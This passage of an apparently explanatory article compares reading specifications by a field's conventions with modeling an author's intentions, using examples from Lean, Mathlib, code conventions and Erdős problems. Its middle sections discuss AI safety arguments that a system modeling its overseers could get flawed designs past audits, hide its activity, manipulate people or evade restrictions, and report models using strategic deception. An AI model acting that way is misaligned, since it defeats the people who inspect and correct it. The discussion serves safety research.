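# Modeling the shared conventions of a field versus modeling an individual author's intentions

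## What a specification leaves unsaid, and two kinds of knowledge that could fill it

In mathematics and programming, a specification is the text, formula, tests or examples that state a task, such as a conjecture in a journal or a one-line request for a function. Specifications are often ambiguous, so the solver, a person or an AI system, must first decide what the task is. The solver can draw on field conventions, which are a discipline's shared norms about what a term, notation or kind of request means by default, and on knowledge of the person who wrote the specification. These two sources sometimes suggest different tasks, and researchers disagree about how much a solver can work out from conventions alone.

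### Why something is always missing

Philosophers of computer science distinguish a specification from the intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses the example of customers who want a phone app that blocks calls from call centers. That wish is the intention. The specification lists requirements: keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, and check each incoming call against it. Once developers adopt the specification, a program that departs from it is wrong. In the philosopher Raymond Turner's words, the specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". But developers also revise specifications that turn out to misstate what the clients wanted, so a specification can itself be wrong if it doesn't match its author's intention, which is what the particular person who wrote it wanted it to require.

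In *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding*, Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977) observed that writers of informal specifications deliberately omit much of what they believe the reader can infer from context. In a companion paper of the same year, *Informality in Program Specifications*, they proposed a computer tool that would fill in these partial descriptions. They considered omission useful because a short description keeps both writer and reader focused on the points that matter. If no valid interpretation of a partial description fits the context, the description contradicts something else in the specification. If exactly one fits, the tool can complete the description by itself. If several fit, they concluded, the tool has to ask the user.

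A formal language narrows the gap but does not close it. In *A Simple Approach*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described the ideal specification as a contract so complete that user and implementer need, in principle, no further communication, and the implementer can show compliance by "logic rather than contract law". Yet in a chapter of *Specifying Systems* published on InformIT, Lamport calls a specification an abstraction that describes some aspects of a system and ignores others. Lamport's hardware example treats the voltages on several wires as if they changed at the same instant. An engineer who knew only that specification would not learn that one signal must wait until the others have stabilized. Such a contract covers only what its writer thought worth stating. As a result, many different programs can satisfy one formal specification, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated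 Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out, and the user may want only some of them.

A solver can read an incomplete specification literally or charitably. A literal reader does exactly what the words or symbols state, even where that makes the task trivial or useless, while a charitable reader does the sensible task that the specification was supposed to state. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The specification required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong". But an empty list always meets both conditions, so on a literal reading a program that always returns an empty list is correct. Any programmer would see that the result should contain all the shared elements.

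Reading a request charitably does not always settle which task is meant, though. Another of Lahiri's examples is the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both are sensible things to want, so the solver needs to know something more to choose between them.

It also needs to notice that it lacks something, and current systems are poor at this. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether models could tell when they lacked the context to judge whether a formal statement was faithful to its informal source. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models, but it recognized such cases as undecidable only 28.2% of the time. Opus 4.8 did so 1.6% of the time. Balzer's rule of asking the user when several interpretations fit is sound, but a solver won't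 apply it if it finds only one interpretation.

### One request, two medians

Suppose an author asks for a function `median(xs)` that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length, the median is the middle value after sorting. A list of even length has two middle values, and the author hasn't specified what to do with them.

When a list has an even number of values, the convention in statistics is to average the two middle values to get the median. The Python documentation's *statistics* page describes this as the common method, and Python's `median` function follows it, returning 4 for the list 1, 3, 5, 7. A solver that has learned the convention will write the averaging version even if it has no information about the author.

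This author's numbers are prices, and the program uses the result to look up the product with the median price. The result therefore has to be in the list, and the author wants the lower of the two middle values, which is 3 here. The averaging version returns 4, and no product costs 4. Python has a separate function, `median_low`, that returns the lower value, and the documentation recommends it to people who prefer the median to be an actual data point. Steven D'Aprano, who wrote Python's `statistics` module, said in a mailing-list post (2019) that the choice of method is entirely up to the person doing the calculation, and depends on their needs and on what they are measuring. Averaging can produce an impossible answer, such as "2.35 children".

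A solver can easily learn a convention from manuals, textbooks and existing code, and then apply it to every author. The main difficulty is knowing which field's convention applies. In algorithms courses, "median" often means the lower of the two middle values. Slides from a Stanford University course adopt that meaning "for consistency", and Temple University's *Median and Order Statistics* lists it as the textbook default. If the same request had come up in an algorithms class, a solver would have written the right function for this author by following convention alone.

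Knowledge of the author takes more work to acquire. Author-specific evidence is information about what one author meant, such as earlier papers, code or answers to questions. Here the line of code that performs the lookup would be enough, and an older program in which the same author used `median_low` probably would be too. If neither is available, the solver can ask. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that looks for inputs on which its candidate programs disagree, turns them into tests, and has the user accept or reject each one. One test with an even number of prices would show which median the author meant. But somebody has to gather such evidence afresh for every author, it may be out of date or may not exist, and each question takes up the author's time. There is no shortcut, because, as Lahiri stresses, only the user can finally confirm that a specification is correct.

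### The distinction in symbols

Let m stand for a possible meaning of the specification, s for the specification itself, F for the conventions of the field, and A for information about the author. A solver that works from conventions forms the probabilities

P(m | s, F),

which express how likely each meaning is, given the specification and the conventions. A solver that also uses what it knows about the author forms

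P(m | s, F, A).

For the median request, P(m | s, F) is highest for averaging the two middle values. Once A includes the lookup code, P(m | s, F, A) puts nearly all its weight on the lower middle value.

The dispute is over how much A adds. If the two distributions are the same for every m, A adds nothing, because the specification and the conventions already capture whatever the author's circumstances could reveal. A can also shift the probabilities without changing which meaning is most likely. The solver then grows more or less confident but writes the same program. In practice, A's value depends on how often it changes the choice, as it does for the median, and how much the change improves the result. For an ideal solver with accurate probabilities, extra information never makes choices worse on average, leaving aside the effort of getting it. An argument against using A must therefore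 rest on that effort, the risk of misjudging the author, or the abilities the solver needs to use A.

Psychologists have built a model of conversation with much the same structure. In Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, a listener holds beliefs at two levels. The symbol Θ stands for the meanings the listener expects across a whole community, and φₖ for the meanings that one partner, k, attaches to words. After observing that partner's behavior, Dₖ, the listener updates both by Bayes' rule:

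P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) P(φₖ | Θ) P(Θ).

The last two factors represent what the listener expects of anyone in the community, much as F does. The factor P(Dₖ | φₖ) measures how well a hypothesis about this partner's meanings predicts what the partner has done, which is the role A plays. Without observations, that factor drops out and the listener falls back on convention. The parallel is close but imperfect, because Hawkins and colleagues model a partner's private vocabulary, whereas the author of the median request may use the word as everyone else does but have an unusual need.

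A separate question is whether using A requires a human model, meaning a representation of people's beliefs, goals, approval or reasoning that a system can use to predict them. Some AI safety researchers would like solvers to do without one because they worry that a system able to predict people could also learn to manipulate them. Reading the lookup code does not seem to require a human model. The code requires a value from the list, and a solver can establish that as it would any other fact about a program.

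Other uses of A depend on a view of what the author knew and was trying to convey. Suppose the author supplied a single example, with an odd number of prices. A solver might reason that someone who cared about even-length lists would have included one, and conclude that this author never thought about them. This is pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means by asking why they chose these words or examples over others. So whether a piece of evidence requires a human model depends on how the solver uses it.

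The generic author is an intermediate case between the two distributions. This is an imagined practitioner who is competent and cooperative but has no traits peculiar to any one person. A solver can ask what such a practitioner would most likely mean by `median(xs)` without knowing anything about the real author. People do something similar with strangers. Hawkins and colleagues note that a customer can order an espresso at any café in the United States and expect roughly the same drink. They also recount a 1992 experiment in which pairs of people described the same figures to each other over six rounds and settled on short labels. When a newcomer replaced the listener, the speakers went back to long descriptions. They distinguished what they could expect anyone to understand from what they had worked out with one partner.

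The generic author has a formal counterpart in mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) defines a probability distribution over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing a given sentence. The definition refers to mathematicians' judgments but not to any particular mathematician, so it is hard to say whether modeling the generic author counts as modeling a field's shared conventions or an individual author's intentions.

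### Lean and Mathlib

Much of the evidence about how machines interpret mathematics comes from formalization, which means translating an informal statement into a language that a computer can check. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, define formalization relative to a criterion for when the informal and formal statements mean the same thing. They concede that such a criterion is hard to state because informal language is ambiguous, and that in practice people use an approximation that a computer can evaluate.

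The usual target language is Lean, a proof assistant. The Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* describes a proof assistant as software for defining objects, stating their properties and proving that those properties hold. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that only checks proofs, according to the language reference from Lean's developers. Volunteers have built a library for Lean called Mathlib. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems. Most people who work in Lean take their definitions from Mathlib, so it also serves as a large written record of what mathematical terms conventionally mean.

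Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check that the statement is the one somebody had in mind. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured the difference with an AI agent that translated 227 statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed, but only 131 of those met the study's standard for keeping the original meaning. The standard was a little too strict, since human reviewers found 13 of the 67 rejected translations faithful. Lean had accepted the other 54 even though they meant the wrong thing.

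A misformalization is a formal statement that does not capture the intended informal one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, gives an example. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote that the coefficient of every power of the variable must be odd. In Lean, as in ordinary algebra, the coefficients beyond a polynomial's highest power are all zero, and zero is even, so no polynomial meets the definition. A mathematician would stop at the highest power without thinking about it, and the contributors later corrected the definition to match. When an AI system proves one of the open conjectures in the collection, people inspect the result by hand, since the proof may have settled a misformalized version.

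### What is in dispute

The choice between modeling conventions and modeling authors depends on coverage, separability and the harm done by errors. Coverage is the share of cases in which conventions alone lead the solver to the task the author wanted. Those cases would include the odd polynomials but not the product lookup. Separability is whether a system can learn how practitioners use words without also acquiring a human model, even though conventions are themselves facts about what people expect of one another. If it cannot, a solver that ignores A loses useful information and gains little safety.

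The harm done by errors matters because some misreadings are harder to notice than others. A lookup for a product that costs exactly 4 fails at once, and the author fixes the function within minutes. If the program had searched for the nearest price instead, it would have returned a product every time, and the author might never have learned that the function computed the wrong median.

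## Why some researchers want solvers that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, urged researchers to work more on AI that does not model humans. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Their argument is also relevant to solvers, because they give theorem proving as an example of a task that might not depend on people at all.

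Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people really want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval by someone with limited time to look. A human model, in their sense, represents these procedures. Their example is a system that accurately predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. Their main argument starts from the fact that a person can say yes to a proposal that isn't what they want.

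### The independent audit

Suppose an AGI has to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its builders think they have made it safe but aren't certain. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones to see how it handles unfamiliar input. Each time, it produces a design that looks sensible, with supporting arguments and metrics. The builders must now decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

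How much inspectors can learn by reviewing a system's railway design depends on what the system models. If it models tracks, tunnels and timetables but not its inspectors, it cannot tailor a bad design to get past them. If it can predict what they will approve, a bad design may reach them with only the faults they would miss. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a search for designs that people approve of will turn up bad ones that look good, especially if those are easier to produce than good ones.

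The reasoning is easy to put into symbols. Let G mean that a design is good and L that it looks good to the inspectors. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | L) / P(not G | L) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(L | G) / P(L | not G)].

The last ratio measures how strongly the inspectors' approval indicates that a design is good. The system's knowledge of the inspectors raises P(L | not G), the chance that a bad design looks good, which lowers the ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all designs are good and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the system's knowledge of the inspectors gets 80% of its bad designs approved, only about 53% of approved designs are good, close to the 50% before inspection.

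That comparison assumes that both systems produce good designs equally often, which may be unfair to the one that models people. Transit systems are for people, and a system that understands people may design them better. If 90% of its designs were good before inspection, about 91% of the approved ones would be good. But nearly all of the inspectors' confidence would then come from their prior belief about the system, which the inspection was supposed to test.

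Kumar and Garrabrant argue that when a system models people, its output becomes less independent of the people who audit it. They compare the system to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. The higher that student's score, the less it shows about how well they know the subject. Leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Builders who spot a flawed design will debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favors versions whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this effect weaker because it acts once per round of debugging, not throughout the system's search.

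In mathematics, Lean's kernel is an unusually good independent check on proofs, but it doesn't check whether the formal statements mean what the author intended. An author who reviews a formalization is in the same position as the transit inspectors. A solver that could predict which discrepancies this author tends to overlook could get a misformalization approved.

### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

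Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. What a faulty system does depends on what it models, and the worst outcomes require a model of people. In their toy example, the objective has the wrong sign. A system with an objective about puzzles then fails at puzzles, but one whose objective represents what people value optimizes for what they hate. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind later in 2019, when a code change flipped the sign of the reward while it was training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. Raters had been giving very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

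A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can predict what they will overlook and how they will react, which makes it easier for the system to hide its activity or manipulate them. "Thoughts on Human Models" states that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small change could turn one into the other. If a system cares about human values, an outsider can also extract concessions from it by threatening those values.

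Their last two reasons depend more on how closely the model resembles a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating beings that matter morally but exist only inside a computation. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be such a being. A system that predicts people who plan and pursue goals might also end up containing a planner with goals of its own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes this only slightly more likely. Both possibilities seem remote for a system that only guesses which median a programmer wants, but the audit problem does not, because it requires only a solver that can predict what one reader will accept.

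### The difficulty of turning vague tasks into precise ones

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their case decisive and listed several difficulties. It isn't obvious how to make good use of a system that knows nothing about people, and even a superhuman theorem prover wouldn't automatically lead to a better future. Some of the human abilities most worth automating may also carry information about human preferences, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about its designer.

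The most serious difficulty for a solver that does not model people is specifying its tasks. People leave things out of explicit objectives, so the usual remedy is to state the task loosely and let the machine work out what they mean. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how anyone could automate that step without modeling humans. Either people would have to do all the work of converting useful tasks into precise ones that make no reference to people, or they would need a system that could do it without a human model.

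Interpreting problems by convention might be one way to build such a system, though Kumar and Garrabrant don't discuss it. A solver that had learned a field's conventions could choose the most probable meaning of a loosely worded conjecture without any information about its author, as with the odd polynomials. This would resolve the difficulty only where a field has settled conventions. Number theory has many, but no convention determines how much farther passengers should walk so that trains can make fewer stops. The solver would also have to learn conventions without learning to predict people, and even then it might not avoid the risks that motivated the proposal.

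### STEM AI and the exchange with Shah

The idea of keeping an AI from modeling minds is older than the 2019 essay. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that models material objects and technology extremely well, but that its designers have prevented from modeling minds in more than an approved amount of detail. STEM AI, a 2020 proposal, is more specific about training. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which reveal some of what a model is computing, to check that it never reasons about anything else.

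A solver that does not model people could be very valuable if it solved problems like protein folding. But it could get around the restriction by building a second model that thinks about things the first does not. It also couldn't help researchers align later AI systems with what people want, because that work requires thinking about people.

In 2021 Garrabrant discussed this approach with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and gave a reason for it that was not in the essay. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of serious effort, overseers might be able to tell a system thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans. But he thought they would have no hope of telling a system that models people for legitimate purposes from one that models them to manipulate them. If so, overseers could enforce a ban on all thought about people but not a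 ban on manipulation alone.

Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but was more optimistic about oversight. Shah also argued that systems model humans to varying degrees, depending mainly on the task and not on where the training feedback comes from. A system that does marketing needs a lot of information about people, while one that does physics needs little, even if people train it.

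Garrabrant replied that people who oversee a system's reasoning add more information about people to it than the task requires. Shah accepted this and restated it as a difference between feedback on results and feedback on process. Scoring the results of a physics calculation requires little reference to people, whereas feedback on process reflects human ideas of good reasoning, so the system learns about people from it. Shah guessed, with an admittedly made-up number, that process feedback might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold. In a sales or marketing system, it would add perhaps 1%, because the task already supplies so much information about people.

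Doing without process feedback is also risky, because the system has to discover how to reason by itself, and people may find the result alien and hard to check. Garrabrant considered the two risks different in kind and wanted researchers to study both. Shah thought that approaches using human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also feared that a STEM system far beyond human ability, if it had goals, would have a reason to learn about people and could do so very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

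By Shah's distinction, formal mathematics depends on people for interpretations but not for results. Lean's kernel gives feedback on results without human input, so a system could in principle learn to prove theorems from that feedback alone. No such checker exists for interpretations, so to teach a system whether a formal statement captures an informal one, developers need people's judgments or a record of how people use the terms.

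### Training on less information about people

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that researchers could make advanced AI less likely to develop human models by default. Since then, the leading systems have learned mostly from human text and have gained some ability to model people in the process. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed two families of models through training and tested whether they could tell what a character with a mistaken belief would think. Performance improved during training and was best in large models trained on a lot of text, but it wasn't robust. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) found that models released before mid-2025 failed every task in a similar behavioral test. More recent models matched people at modeling what others know and believe, and reasoning models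 readily used strategic deception.

Some researchers still propose restricted systems, but usually with different restrictions or motives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI agent trained on a limited dataset for one task might be safe to operate, but warns that narrow agents could still collude. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a system with no desires of its own. It would learn from data that separates what is true from what somebody said, so it would need to track people's claims, which a strict STEM AI would never see. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, calls for a foundation model that combines data and knowledge from many sciences, but its aim is better science, not safety.

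The 2019 essay also suggested training AI in a computer-generated virtual world instead of on human text and video. One experiment comes close to this. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on grids of cells that change according to simple, randomly generated rules. The grids contain no language and nothing about people. After training on 164 million tokens of this data (tokens are the small units a model reads), the models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster. The grids also worked better as preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of natural language.

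On a set of grade-school math problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose modestly, from 36.6% to 37.9%. The models still needed human text, as much as 98 billion tokens for the largest. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all the initial training on synthetic data and to use a small, curated collection of natural language only to teach meaning. This plan would reduce exposure to human writing but not end it, because an interpreter of specifications still has to learn meaning.

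The alternative is to keep human text and filter it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of suspect terms and a machine-learning classifier to remove documents related to biological threats before training. According to the University of Oxford, this removed about 8–9% of the data, and the resulting models resisted more than 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the knowledge. Anthropic instead routed what a model learned about virology, cybersecurity and two other subjects into separate modules. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as well as never training on it, without harming general performance.

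Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the test subject. Their largest filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. On medical text, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for its use on powerful systems.

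*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out what people write about AI, a subject closer to human behavior. Models trained without this material misbehaved less often. Even here, though, adding examples of AI systems behaving well helped far more than removing text.

Nobody appears to have tried the same with knowledge of people in general, and it would be much harder. Medical text is mostly about medicine, but nearly everything people write reveals something about what they believe and want, including a textbook's warning that students often confuse two definitions. Models can learn from even small traces of a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford could also say fairly clearly what their models should forget and retain. That is harder for a solver that reads by convention, because the textbook's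 warning records both how mathematicians use a term, which the solver should retain, and what their readers tend to believe, which it should forget.

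## The case for reading by the conventions of the field

Readers of mathematics routinely correct a statement without knowing who wrote it. A standard theorem of analysis says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) Read literally, the theorem is false, because the empty set is also compact, and a function with no values has no maximum. Mathematicians assume the set is nonempty whoever the author is, and a solver that had learned this convention could do the same.

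*The Faithfulness Gap* compares three translations of this theorem into Lean, all of which Lean accepts as well formed. The faithful version adds the missing condition. Another leaves it out and is false. The last adds the condition but reverses two quantifiers, so it states only that for every point y in the set, some point x has a value at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y.

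### What competent readers would accept

The paper's definition of faithfulness starts from its distribution over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept, which it calls the interpretation distribution and writes D_N for a sentence N. A candidate translation F is ε-faithful to N if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε, where I is drawn from D_N.

T is the background theory, here Lean with Mathlib, and T ⊢ F ↔ I means that T proves that F and I are equivalent. So F must be provably equivalent to acceptable readings whose total probability is at least 1 − ε. The definition requires equivalence rather than identity because two mathematicians who agree on what a sentence means may formalize it differently.

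Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime number between two consecutive squares, makes a convenient example. The probabilities here are invented.

| Formal reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| For every n ≥ 1, some prime p satisfies n² < p < (n+1)² | 0.70 |
| For every n ≥ 1, some prime p satisfies n² ≤ p ≤ (n+1)² | 0.20 |
| For all sufficiently large n, some prime p satisfies n² < p < (n+1)² | 0.10 |
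| For every n ≥ 0, some prime p satisfies n² < p < (n+1)² | 0 |

No square is prime, so the readings with < and ≤ for every n ≥ 1 are equivalent. A candidate that matches one therefore matches both, which together hold 0.90 of the distribution, so it is 0.1-faithful. A candidate that covers only sufficiently large n matches just 0.10, because it leaves an unknown number of smaller cases open. The version that starts at n = 0 is false, since there is no prime between 0 and 1, and no competent mathematician would accept it. But a careless translator could easily produce it, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

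A solver that reads by convention would choose the candidate with the largest total, 0.90, without referring to Legendre. The remaining 0.10 is the smallest ε of any candidate, and it measures how far the field is from agreeing on what the sentence means.

The definition fails for theorems that T can already prove, because any two provable statements are provably equivalent. The trivial version of the maximum theorem would therefore count as perfectly faithful to the real one. A natural fix is to count an equivalence only if its proof doesn't depend on settling either statement, as with < and ≤ above.

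In practice, nobody writes the distribution down. The paper's checker generates probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the sentence, and uses Lean to test whether they follow from the candidate translation. This method can miss a departure from convention. In one test, the sentence to translate was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if it sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The checker passed it, and only a separate test of the statement's form flagged the mismatch.

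The paper treats the mismatch as purely a matter of convention, but the monoid version is false. Addition of natural numbers sends only the pair (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A solver that knew what "group" conventionally means would have had no reason to change it.

### Where fields record their conventions

To estimate the distribution, a solver needs evidence of how practitioners use words, and most fields have plenty of it. In mathematics, the obvious sources are textbooks and Mathlib. In software, *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project's norms as scattered across contribution guides, configuration files, automated workflows and the code itself. For example, the contribution guide for Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change,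 which a request for a new feature need not mention.

Projects have also begun to write their conventions down for AI agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes guidance files that an agent's software loads automatically, which explain how a project is organized, which commands to run and which conventions to follow. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census covering thirteen programming languages, found such instructions in the main folder of about one in four popular, active projects on GitHub. Most of the directives come without an explanation, so an agent learns the rule without learning why its author wrote it.

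Much of what a programming team expects isn't written in any guide. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes laws, which a team states and enforces, from mores, which are common practices that nobody has codified. Mores emerge from many small decisions by different people, and even the team's programmers have trouble following all of them. Roughly a third of the code reviews in the study contained feedback about conventions. A newcomer, human or machine, has to infer mores from what people have already done.

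In 2001, *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* described an early system for finding violations of rules in operating system code without being told the rules. Engler, Chen and colleagues wrote templates such as "a must be paired with b", and a program filled in the blanks from the source code. If a call that locks some data is followed by a call that unlocks it 999 times out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception is probably a bug. If the two calls occur together only once, the pairing may be a coincidence.

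Some errors could be found without counting. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null (pointed to nothing) and, if it was, tried to read data through it. The two lines contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, whatever the programmer intended.

The system found hundreds of errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. It also recovered all the instances of rules that the researchers had previously listed by hand, and ten to a hundred times more. The researchers called the inferred rules programmers' "beliefs", but the system inferred them entirely from code. In a project like Linux, most of the rules evolved from the uncoordinated work of hundreds or thousands of developers, so they didn't express any single author's intention.

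Allamanis and colleagues built a system called Naturalize that learns softer conventions, such as how to name things. In one of their examples, a Microsoft developer had called two parameters `res` and `str`. A reviewer objected, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Naturalize could have raised the same objection. It collects names that appear in similar places elsewhere in the project, tries each one, and scores the resulting snippet y by

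s(y) = (1/N) log P_A(y),

where N is the snippet's length in tokens and P_A is a statistical model of the project's code, A. The score is high when the snippet resembles what the project's programmers usually write. This is not the same as favoring common names. Programmers use `i` everywhere, but they rarely write it after `QueryResults`, so it scores badly there. The system also leaves rare names alone in unusual contexts, where a rare name often signals unusual functionality.

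Naturalize suggests a change only if the new snippet outscores the original by a set margin, and it recommends nothing if the code shows no consensus. In the Microsoft project, some empty methods had a space between their braces and others didn't, so there was no convention to follow. When the system made suggestions, its top choice of name was right 94% of the time. Open-source projects accepted 14 of the 18 patches the researchers submitted.

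The system can also draw on a wider community. It does so by mixing two models:

P(y) = λ P_G(y) + (1 − λ) P_A(y).

P_G comes from a large collection of well-regarded projects, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets their weight relative to the current project. An interpreter of mathematical problems could similarly combine the general usage of number theorists with that of one journal or problem collection.

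Language models have since taken over this work, because they can generate rules about what code does, which fixed templates and word statistics mostly cannot express. RepoNorm, built by He and colleagues, still tests its rules against counterexamples, much as Engler's checker did. In Jinja, several filters (functions that transform values in a template) return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list, so the model generated a rule that every filter that reduces a list to one value should do the same. This rule failed when checked against the other filters, because `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string.

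RepoNorm then narrowed the rule to filters that select one element from a list, such as `first`, `random` and `max`, where it held. It did not count `min` and `max` as independent evidence because they share code. RepoNorm accepts a rule, rejects it or marks it for review, and records whether the project requires the practice, recommends it or tends to follow it. In a sample of its rules, 86% were correct.

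However, Li (2026) points out in *Learning to Commit* that current code shows where a project has ended up but not how its maintainers usually make changes. Li's agent therefore practices on the project's history. It tries to resolve an old issue without seeing the answer, compares its attempt with the change the project made, and writes down what it missed for next time.

These methods all assume that people in a group share conventions, so one member's behavior is evidence about what the others expect. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) made this assumption explicit in simulated agents. A newcomer who supposed that most members of a population comply with the same norms while pursuing their own desires could infer the norms from who complied and who didn't.

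### The non-triviality norm

Some conventions concern the kind of request being made rather than what a term means. When a mathematician poses a problem as open, others expect it to have no one-line answer, so a reading that gives it one is suspect, even if it fits the wording best. A reader applying this non-triviality norm would reject the reversed quantifiers in the maximum theorem without any special knowledge of analysis.

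Bayes' rule shows why the norm can outweigh the wording. Let O be the fact that mathematicians list the problem as open. Then

P(m | s, F, O) ∝ P(O | m) P(m | s, F),

where m is a meaning, s the specification and F the field's conventions, as before. Suppose the wording favors a trivial reading by 70% to 30%. Mathematicians would list a problem with that meaning as open only 2% of the time, say, compared with 50% for the harder meaning. The products are 0.014 and 0.15, so the harder reading now has a probability of about 91%. A solver could estimate P(O | m) from published lists of problems without learning who posed this one, although the norm arguably still assumes that somebody posed it for a purpose.

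AI systems that don't read problems by the conventions of the field can waste a lot of effort. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online database. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 50 of the agent's 63 technically correct solutions answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one.

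The wording itself is sometimes wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao recounted that Erdős had misformulated problem 728 in a way that allowed some unwanted trivial solutions, and that others reconstructed it "in the intended spirit" only a few months before an AI system solved it.

The norm of non-triviality can mislead in both directions. Aletheia settled problem 397 as Erdős intended it with a simple counterexample, which a solver that rejected every easy answer would have missed. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 test for selecting China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Aletheia also solved a non-trivial version of problem 75 that wasn't the intended problem, because Erdős had stated it wrongly in the paper from which Bloom copied it. Checking for triviality would not have revealed the error, and Feng and colleagues learned of it only when they consulted outside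 experts.

The norm also depends on the setting, since an exercise at the end of a textbook chapter may well have a one-line answer. In programming, the corresponding norm is that a request should require a program that does some work. The specification that could always be met by returning an empty list violates this norm.

### Listing, discarding and ranking

Together, these conventions suggest a procedure in which the solver lists the readings the words allow, discards the degenerate ones, and ranks the rest by how often practitioners use the words that way. Degenerate readings include those that are trivially true, fail only at a boundary case such as n = 0, or cannot be satisfied, like the definition of odd polynomials that no polynomial met.

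The solver should group readings that differ only in form before ranking them. Mensfelt and colleagues note that one informal expression can have several formalizations that differ in names, structure or level of abstraction. If the solver counted these separately, a popular meaning with many formal versions could rank below a less popular meaning with only one.

The order of the steps also matters. If the solver ranked the readings first and stopped at the top one, it would choose the most common meaning of a term even when that meaning makes the answer obvious. If every reading is degenerate, the problem may really be easy, and the solver should give the short answer along with its doubts.

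One of the ambiguities that misled Aletheia was the word "convolution". For two functions f and g on the positive integers, additive convolution at n sums f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution sums it over all pairs with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1, the results at n = 6 are 5 and 4. Neither reading is trivial in general, so the solver can't choose between them by discarding a trivial one and has to look at usage. In a problem about divisors the word usually means Dirichlet convolution, and in one about sums of integers it usually means additive convolution.

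Bloom's website states the conventions its problems use, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the subtle misreadings to ambiguities about such conventions. This is good evidence for reading by convention, because the missing information was a set of definitions, not anything about Erdős's life or goals. But the definitions belong to one collection of problems, so a solver that knew only how number theorists generally use the terms might still have chosen the wrong reading.

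### Norms and values

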